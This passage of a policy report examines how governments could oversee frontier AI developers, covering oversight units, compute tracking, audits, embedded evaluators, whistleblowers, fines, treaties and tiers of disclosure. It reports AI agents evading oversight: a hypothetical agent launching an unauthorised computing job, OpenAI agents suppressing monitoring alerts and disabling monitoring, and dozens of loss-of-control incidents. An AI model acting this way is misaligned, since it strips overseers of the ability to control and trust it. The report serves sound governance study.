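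This is an impressive amount of expertise for a state government. But the RAISE Act gives the centre no right to examine an unreleased model, so the centre will presumably need the developer's consent. DIGIT must let only authorised personnel read the confidential summaries. The Act doesn't specify whether these can include the centre's academics, who work for a university, so DIGIT will have to decide.

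**The EU AI Office** has the strongest legal position. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model or have independent experts do so, and can ask for access to the model and its source code. It may do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. These powers depend on the European market, so the office would have trouble applying them to a model that Tarn used only in Oregon. The office is also less independent than the regulator Hilton had in mind, because it is part of the European Commission, which has trade and industrial policies to defend.

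**The British and American testing bodies** rely mainly on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute's quick tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much a government can learn this way, but a developer that refused to cooperate would not break any law.

The American body began with a similar role but has had a much worse year. Part of the Commerce Department, it was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and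 that Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, became acting director.

CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre still takes part in federal testing of models before release. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

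President Trump announced **the Super Intelligence Force**, a task force for coordinating federal policy, on 4 October. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, but has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The other leaders Trump named head the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, or oversee technology at the Pentagon.

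The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the Force will also review how the government receives reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing authorities. The review could lead to a single federal recipient for such reports. It is less likely to create a new duty to send them, since that would normally require a law.

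The Force is also supposed to both keep the United States ahead in AI and deal with the risks, and these aims can conflict. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton defends the combination by saying that in the early days of aviation the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The example partly works against him. Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's dual mandate in 1996, after the ValuJet crash that year, because promoting an industry can get in the way of policing it.

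Prosecutors have their own task force, which the Justice Department announced in November and which will be the department's main contact with the Force. According to Executive Gov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, one of the task force's leaders wants to strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks. A company that expects its report to reach prosecutors will have its lawyers write it, and may leave out the doubts and near misses that would help a technical reader most.

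### How a unit can fail

An underfunded unit can't evaluate the information it receives. CAISSI's annual budget would cover the computing for 25 investigations like METR's of the Hugging Face incident, at about $400,000 each, with nothing left for salaries. Industry fees are the obvious remedy. Ten companies paying $5 million each would provide $50 million a year, and that fee would be at most 1% of revenue for any company that must register in New York. The RAISE Act already requires large developers to cover DIGIT's costs, though it does not set an amount.

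Fees don't solve the shortage of experts, however. Many people who understand frontier models work for the companies the unit would oversee or left them recently, often with shares. Civil-service pay scales may also prevent the unit from matching their salaries, even when it has the money. Part-time academics, as at Binghamton, are a partial solution. They cost less and keep up with research, but they may have industry grants and can't easily drop their teaching when an incident report arrives.

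This shortage encourages regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen even without bribery. If only Tarn's engineers understand the company's monitoring software, officials will tend to accept their account of it, especially if some of them hope to work at Tarn later. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. OpenAI may only want competent testing, but companies also benefit from a regulator that already knows and trusts them.

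A unit can rotate its inspectors between companies, make departing staff wait before joining one of them, and run its own tests. But a new inspector may need months to learn a company's systems, and a waiting period deters recruits with the most useful experience. The unit's own tests still require access to the company's model, so they reduce its dependence on the company much more where it can demand that access, as in the EU. Private evaluators also depend on AI companies, which can limit their access or stop using them.

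Politicians could also misuse confidential reports. An official could leak the report of Tarn's October incident during a dispute with the company, or suppress a similar finding about a company that the government favours. In the United States, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally, and critics fear that it could alter or mute their findings. The two officials are anonymous, and their account does not show that anyone has changed a result. Supporters of the move say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, which it needs. The findings would be easier to trust if the centre started publishing them again.

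The usual remedy is to make the unit independent. Hilton would have the regulator report directly to Parliament, and a law could also give its head a fixed term. DIGIT lacks this kind of protection because it reports to the superintendent of financial services, who answers to the governor. A unit could also keep a list of every report it passes on, with the recipient and the reason, for legislators to inspect. The list would discourage casual misuse but do little against a president or governor whose party controls the legislature. A very independent unit may also find that nobody in government listens to it during a crisis.

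Leaks can happen without any political motive. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law, including when the office passes them to another body. But a state exemption can't bind a federal agency, which would apply federal law to its own copy. A unit can reduce the risk of leaks by letting each specialist see only the parts they need, but then nobody may connect those parts. For example, a security specialist who reads that Tarn has widened its agents' permissions, and a colleague who reads that the model has become much better at hacking, might each see nothing alarming.

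Finally, officials may file reports without reading them properly. In New York, this would break no rule for the quarterly summaries. A statute could require the unit to reply to every summary within, say, 30 days, and to publish how many it had read and questioned. But staff could meet the deadline with a standard letter, so the published numbers wouldn't show whether they had understood the summaries. From 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, but legislators won't be able to tell from totals whether anyone asked good questions.

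In a more demanding check, state auditors could start from an incident that has become public and search the reports the company filed in the preceding year for warnings the unit missed. They would have to allow for hindsight, since a warning looks clearer once its meaning is known. They would also need clearance and technical help of their own, probably from the same small group of experts.

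## Detecting and punishing non-compliance

An oversight unit can question only the developers it knows about. Tarn could mislead the unit by training its model without registering, by registering but claiming that the run used 9 × 10^25 operations when it used 3 × 10^26, or by filing accurate figures but leaving out the agent that launched an unauthorised job in October.

Officials need different evidence for each breach. Failure to register is hard to detect but fairly easy to prove. In Illinois and New York, for example, a large developer breaks the law by operating without a current disclosure statement (DLA Piper, 2026). To prove that a report is false, officials need a second figure from someone other than the developer. Omissions are the hardest to prove, because a report can leave out important information even if every sentence in it is true.

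A lawsuit in California shows how investigators can uncover incidents that a company has not made public. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains that attorneys general can demand documents and testimony before suing, and OpenAI probably acknowledged the higher number because of this power. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major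 laboratory has, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations, and it is unclear whether any law required OpenAI to publish the other incidents.

A developer can also unknowingly omit information. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company in that position might send the state an incomplete summary in good faith.

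The table compares five sources of evidence.

| Source | Unregistered project | False report | Omission | What size of project it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' customer records | Yes, if the developer rents its chips | Yes, about compute | Rarely | Runs near the legal threshold or above |
| Chip sales and electricity | Sometimes | Yes, about the number of chips | No | Clusters of many thousands of chips |
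| Outside audit | No | Yes | Sometimes | Any project the auditor gets to see |
| Evaluators inside the company | No | Yes | Yes, within their assignment | Down to a single job |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any size, but large teams are likelier to include one |

### Customer records, chips and electricity

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes the same rule for companies that rent out computing power. A provider would verify the identity of anyone buying more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and tell the government about customers who match a high-risk profile. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into operations.

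At 10^15 operations a second per chip, Tarn's run takes about 83 million chip-hours, while a run of 9 × 10^25 operations would need only 25 million. If Tarn rents its chips, the bill would therefore show that its report was false. The bill would also reveal the run if Tarn had never registered.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, think that providers could probably tell whether a customer is training a model or just using one from basic data on how the hardware is running, without reading the customer's code. But providers can't currently check what data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data, so they would catch few omissions.

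The scheme has two large gaps. A developer could divide its work among several providers and stay below the reporting threshold at each, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. More seriously, several leading AI companies own their data centres. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might monitor their own use, and Heim and colleagues would not exempt internal use from the rules, but there would still be no second figure to check a company's report against. President Biden's short-lived 2023 order asked providers to identify foreign customers but not domestic ones.

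Physical evidence helps detect non-compliance by companies that own their chips. Suppose that each of Tarn's 23,000 chips uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The cluster then draws about 35 megawatts, as much as nearly 30,000 American homes, and the local electricity company knows about it. But the load does not show what the chips are doing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions all day can look much like one used to train a secret model, so an official would still need to ask the owner or visit.

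Sales records have a similar limit. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so counting the chips is feasible. But suppose manufacturers have sold a million chips and owners have declared 960,000. The missing 40,000 could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so a count that is 96% complete could miss a frontier training run. Some gap is also normal, because some chips will always be broken, in storage or on their way to a new owner.

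Small clusters are much harder to find. A thousand chips draw about 1.5 megawatts, which would hardly stand out in an industrial district. They would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot yet easily hide a run of that size on such a small cluster. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then in three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about six weeks.

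### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both give its start as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

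The auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, a technology reseller. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive copies.

Such an audit is good at finding broken promises. If Tarn's framework requires a person to approve large computing jobs, a competent auditor will ask for the approvals and compare them with the jobs. With access to the log, the auditor could find the unauthorised job of October. But an audit can find fewer broken promises when a developer's framework is vague. It also won't find an unregistered company, because a company hiding from the state will not hire an auditor.

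Neither California nor New York requires audits (Cooley, 2026). Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with the people who would carry them out. In its original form, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. A register would make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but auditors would still have an incentive to please their clients, especially clients who wanted a certificate to use in court.

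### Evaluators inside companies

An auditor usually arrives after the event, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can watch a model during training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both spoke of giving them access like an employee's.

Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose what access they were given. It also called for the evaluating organisations to have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depended on the findings.

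Anthropic's first choice does not fit these conditions well. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and is paying for the work directly. Its next choice, METR, was better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments.

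Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

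OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
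| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

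A critic says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and he is right about the terms. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

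Apollo won some useful protections. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so they will at least know roughly where the gaps are.

The omissions an evaluator can find depend on its assignment. At Tarn, an evaluator with access to the records of computing jobs would probably notice the October incident, however small it was, while one assigned to review the company's alignment tests might never hear of it. The contracts are also short, so a company could postpone its riskiest work until the evaluators have left. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings do not influence the company's decisions. A voluntary arrangement does not force a company to act on the findings.

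### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who can reveal a project that their company has not declared. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, calls unauthorised use inside a company a major enforcement problem and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers and better tracking of compute.

Larger projects are harder to keep secret. About 200 engineers have access to Tarn's model. If each has a 1% chance of reporting a serious breach, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. For a team of ten, it is under 10%. But colleagues influence each other's decisions. If they see someone lose a job for speaking out, they may all keep quiet.

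Some OpenAI staff may already have drawn that lesson. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, that fear makes both whistleblowing and embedded evaluation less effective.

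California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who stopped Tarn's unauthorised job might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting that Tarn had broken the law.

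Whistleblower duties will apply in Illinois from 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which James announced on 17 November, will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will also give technical help to investigators elsewhere in her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still looking for lawyers in late November.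 An engineer's tip is only a lead, so the unit will need people who can tell whether logs or computing bills support it.

### What a penalty has to exceed

A company that cares only about money will comply if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than what it gains by cheating:

p × F > G

Because p cannot exceed 1, a fine smaller than the gain does not deter such a company even if officials catch every offender.

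American state fines are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York can also charge $1,000 a day for some failures to file and for false information in a disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing. In Europe, the AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

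In August 2026 Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. The table shows the scale of the fines for a company with revenue of $65 billion, with an assumed gain of $100 million from hiding an incident, perhaps by avoiding a delay to a release. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it in revenue | Detection chance needed to deter |
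|---|---|---|---|
| New York's daily charge, for 90 days | $90,000 | 44 seconds | Cannot deter |
| First violation in any of the three states | $1 million | 8 minutes | Cannot deter |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 24 minutes | Cannot deter |
| EU maximum, 3% | $1.95 billion | 11 days | About 5% |

These are maximum penalties, and a regulator may well impose less. The EU would also base its fine on the previous financial year's turnover, which is lower than the current annual rate for a company growing this fast. Even so, the gap between the American and European fines is very large. The state fines are light for smaller companies too. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, roughly the smallest that the full rules cover, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours.

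The number of violations can matter more than the fine for each one. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, and asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled customers. Lawmakers who want a predictable deterrent should specify how to count violations, for example by treating each month of a continuing omission as a new one.

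The suit also asks OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. That is fair, but it can't deter violations on its own. A company that loses its gains only when it is caught still profits on average, so it needs to face a fine as well.

Some companies may comply even when fines are small, because they care about their reputations and many of their staff want to obey the law, but small fines add little to these reasons. If a laboratory expects strong AI to bring it extraordinary wealth or power, G may be so large that no fine would deter it.

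### Contracts, orders and personal liability

Losing customers can hurt a company much more than a fine. Suppose Tarn earns $600 million a year, 30% of it from banks and public bodies whose contracts require a valid registration. If Tarn let its registration lapse, it would risk losing $180 million a year, 180 times the maximum fine for a first violation. This sanction works best against established companies and has no effect on a laboratory with no customers yet.

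Such a laboratory still needs computing power. Heim and colleagues would let cloud providers restrict access for customers that break the rules, and Egan and Heim note that a provider can cut off access at any time, whereas a chip is hard to retrieve once sold. An order to stop is stronger than a fine because it takes away the gain. It can also ruin a company that turns out to be innocent, so a court should be able to review it within days. Ordinary lawsuits are much slower. California sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, and a judgment could take years.

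Personal liability would give executives a reason to check what they sign. Under the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to ten years. The three state AI laws, by contrast, fine companies. A law could require a named executive to certify each quarterly summary and could punish those who knowingly lie. It should not punish honest mistakes about how a model will behave, because that would deter sensible people from taking the job.

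### Where a state's power ends

The federal government may try to block state rules. In November 2025 Congress was considering a clause in a defence bill that would have overridden state laws on AI risks, and a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the clause out of the final bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with onerous rules could also lose federal money, according to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*.

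Unlike an act of Congress, an executive order can't override a state law, so the task force has to win in court. Its two main arguments are that a state burdens trade between states when it regulates models used everywhere, and that making a company publish statements violates its freedom of speech. A confidential report to an office is probably easier to defend against the free-speech argument than a published framework, so states that worry about losing might rely more on the quarterly summaries.

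Congress could do more to enforce transparency than three states can by passing a law with its own reports, inspectors and large fines. If it only cancelled the state laws, most American developers would be left with voluntary pledges.

The laws formally cover any developer, foreign or domestic, whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, as Crowell & Moring point out. But if a foreign laboratory has no offices, assets or paying customers in the United States, a state can win a judgment and never collect it. American cloud companies could refuse to serve the laboratory, but this would have little effect if the laboratory had enough chips of its own. Heim and colleagues warn that developers may move to countries with weaker rules unless other governments adopt similar ones.

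Military projects mostly fall outside these laws. New York's definition of a developer leaves out government bodies, and the EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A private contractor might count as a developer under state law, but rules on classified information could prevent it from telling a state office much, and an employee who disclosed such information might face prosecution. Another country could still detect a large military data centre from satellite images and electricity records, but it could not tell from them what was being trained there.

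### What a treaty could add

Governments that distrust each other would need to check each other's compliance themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out one of the most detailed plans for doing so. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The plan is a ban, but a treaty that required only disclosure could use many of the same mechanisms.

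The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval and monitoring. To enforce this, countries would declare and locate their existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and watch for unusual electricity use. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

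A group with 16 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could pass the lower threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper one and almost 200 years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit therefore makes an undeclared frontier run on a single small cluster implausible. Somebody could still build several clusters and link them, and inspectors would have trouble searching every building that could hold 16 chips.

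A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would lead to human extinction, would restrict AI research as well as hardware. Without restrictions on research, better algorithms would weaken any limit on hardware. The draft suggests that an international agency could check compliance by interviewing researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields, placing auditors in high-risk organisations, and monitoring researchers' employment and whereabouts. Interviews could reveal projects that leave no trace in chip or electricity records. The draft also raises the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

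Scher and colleagues accept that under their agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Some existing models already exceed their upper threshold. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement, but a reader who thinks the chance is far lower will probably disagree.

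Disclosure alone would be much less of a burden on countries, because they could declare large clusters and training runs and accept inspections without stopping any research. It would also give less protection, since a country could honestly declare a dangerous project and then continue it.

The liberty objection is strongest against tracking people. Interviewing the few hundred people who run the largest projects is comparable to what nuclear inspectors do. Tracking the whereabouts of everyone who once worked in a neighbouring field would affect thousands of people who have done nothing wrong, and an authoritarian government could use the same records against its critics. Such tracking might also discourage researchers from studying AI safety, which often requires the same skills. A treaty could instead limit interviews to current staff at declared sites, with a lawyer present and protection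 for those who report violations, but inspectors would then be more likely to miss a small group working in secret.

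## How much to disclose, and to whom

Suppose an oversight unit has a full and truthful account of Tarn's model, including the October incident. It could keep the account secret, publish it, or share it with an auditor or with Tarn's competitors. Current proposals range from submitting a few confidential reports to publishing almost all AI research as it happens.

### Four audiences for one finding

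In August, Tarn's tests show that its new model finds software flaws much better than any public model. The table lists what four audiences could do if they knew this.

| Audience | How it could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Repair software early, check Tarn's reasoning, press for safeguards | Criminals learn what is possible and try to steal or copy the model |
| Government unit | Warn cyber agencies, question Tarn about security | Leak the finding, or use the model for spying |
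| Approved auditors | Test the model and its safeguards | Give false reassurance after a narrow check |
| Rival developers | Spot a reckless shortcut, look for the same danger in their own models | Copy the methods or cut their own safety work to catch up |

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) considers who would benefit from each kind of early disclosure. If Tarn published the dates of its training run, schools and retraining providers could prepare for the new model, but Kestrel could also bring forward its own release. Belfield wants governments and companies to weigh such benefits and drawbacks. He is more definite about security. A company could state publicly whether its data centre is secure enough, but tell only its home government how it protects the weights. Keeping the location secret probably achieves less, because outsiders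 can often see power plants and grid connections in satellite images.

Officials can act on the finding in ways nobody else can. A cyber agency can help Tarn keep spies out, and a testing institute can keep staff free for the day training ends. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can brief officials informally about a new capability, separately from any formal incident report. But Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about capabilities makes it easier for a government to take over a project, since officials can see when and where to step in. That could be a danger or a safeguard, depending largely on the government.

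Auditors can see details that would be risky to publish. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. If he had published them immediately, attackers could have used them before Anthropic fixed them.

Auditors learn only what the terms of their access allow. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies answered a questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI internally. The METR employee who ran the exercise describes its limits on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk from misaligned models, so METR could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the employee compared the process to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking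 the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could redact what they had supplied. For months only a small group at METR could discuss the material, and when the group could talk to others, they raised many considerations it had missed.

Competitors understand the evidence best. If Tarn skips a safety test, Kestrel's engineers will notice, and Kestrel has a commercial reason to complain. But the two companies may keep quiet about a risky practice they share, because exposing it could bring regulation on both. Charnock and colleagues add that a company might excuse its own weak rules by pointing to a competitor whose rules are weaker. Private exchanges between competitors can also raise problems under competition law. Belfield suggests limiting them to what is necessary or running them through a third party or a government.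 He sees no such problem if companies tell the public or a government.

### Giving each audience a different amount

The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) is a proposal by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. They worried that a company could build a system of world-changing capability almost entirely in secret. They proposed four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments:

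1. When a laboratory first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, it tells the public that the capability exists, but not how it achieved it.
2. The laboratory publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
3. It publishes its safety cases, with redactions if necessary. Outsiders can criticise them, but no official has to approve them.
4. The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks, starting from the protections in the last version of SB 1047.

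The measure on new capabilities would make the most difference. Tarn would have to announce its model's hacking ability in August, six months before the state laws require a public report. The main weakness is that Tarn's own safety plan defines which capabilities count as major, so a vague plan would produce few announcements. The proposal would also let the federal AI Safety Institute make the announcement without naming the company, but with so few frontier developers, people would probably guess which one it was. The institute's successor, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has stopped publishing its own safety reports, so it looks like a poor choice for the job today.

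Publishing a model's intended goals lets users tell whether a behavior is a fault or a deliberate choice, and lets many readers check the document for mistakes. It cannot prove that the company trained the model to follow those goals and no others.

Disclosure needs more caution in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides the results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted networks of experts, and those that stay private. A result reaches a wider audience only if there is high confidence that it won't help anyone do harm, either directly or by drawing attention to a dangerous idea. Restricting results by default seems right for tests related to biological weapons, but it would be hard to defend for information such as how many changes to the training code a human reviews.

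Charnock and colleagues write that a company can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing particular weaknesses. They consider the details of a monitoring system more sensitive, because a malicious user or a misaligned model could use them to avoid detection. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* also accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security. It recommends that laboratories publish their policies for scaling up models, disclosing dangerous capabilities and managing internal use. It also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public can learn of violations.

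The next table shows one plausible division for Tarn, based on these proposals.

| Information | Public | Government unit | Auditors | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of the model | In full | In full | In full | In full |
| New hacking ability | That it exists | Test results | Access to the model | That it exists |
| Planned compute and dates | Rough figures once the run has begun | Exact figures in January | Exact figures | Rough figures once the run has begun |
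| Monitoring system | General description | Description and test results | Permission to attack it | General description |
| October incident | Summary after Tarn fixes the weakness | Immediate report | Full log | Summary, with advice on prevention |
| Architecture and training methods | Nothing | Only what affects the risk | What the assignment requires | Nothing |

This division protects Tarn's most valuable secrets, but the public must trust the unit and the auditors to ask good questions and to speak up if the answers are bad.

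### Total research transparency

The AI 2040 plan would remove most of that need for trust by letting everyone see almost all frontier research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released the plan in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. It depends on the United States and China agreeing to regulate frontier AI together. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo says the plan's first principle is buying time and its second is total research transparency.

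The plan separates two types of data centre. Inference data centres only run approved models, for example to answer customers' questions. Research data centres have the chips for experiments and training runs. Technology companies would still own and run them, but American and Chinese auditors would check that they log their activities. The information from research data centres would go into three databases:

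- **The opaque internal database** holds model weights, the values a model computes as it runs, some datasets and some training settings. No human can view its contents directly, not even the company's own researchers.
- **The transparent internal database** holds everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only researchers on site can open it directly.
- **The transparent public database** is open to everyone. It records all the information that enters or leaves the research data centre, including researchers' work with the chips and outsiders' questions.

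An outsider could request anything in the transparent internal database, or have an AI search it and write a report on a field of research. Anything released would also go into the public database.

Outgoing data could not exceed about one megabyte per second, and people would bid for a share of this capacity in a continuous auction. The limit makes it harder to steal model weights. Tarn's model has 2 trillion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take up 4 terabytes:

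4 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 4 × 10^6 seconds, or about 46 days

Stealing the weights would take 46 days using the whole connection, and somebody would surely notice. Hiding the theft in 1% of the traffic would take almost 13 years, although compressing the weights could shorten this considerably. Stealing 100 megabytes of code would take under two minutes, so the limit protects finished models much better than the methods for building them. The plan accepts this and predicts that almost all algorithms will become public immediately.

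Anyone could also buy computing time in the research data centres and get the same access as a company's own researchers. A university team could repeat Tarn's safety tests on a half-trained model instead of relying on a summary. A large company could still outbid the university for chips and bandwidth, but it could not keep private any data it took out.

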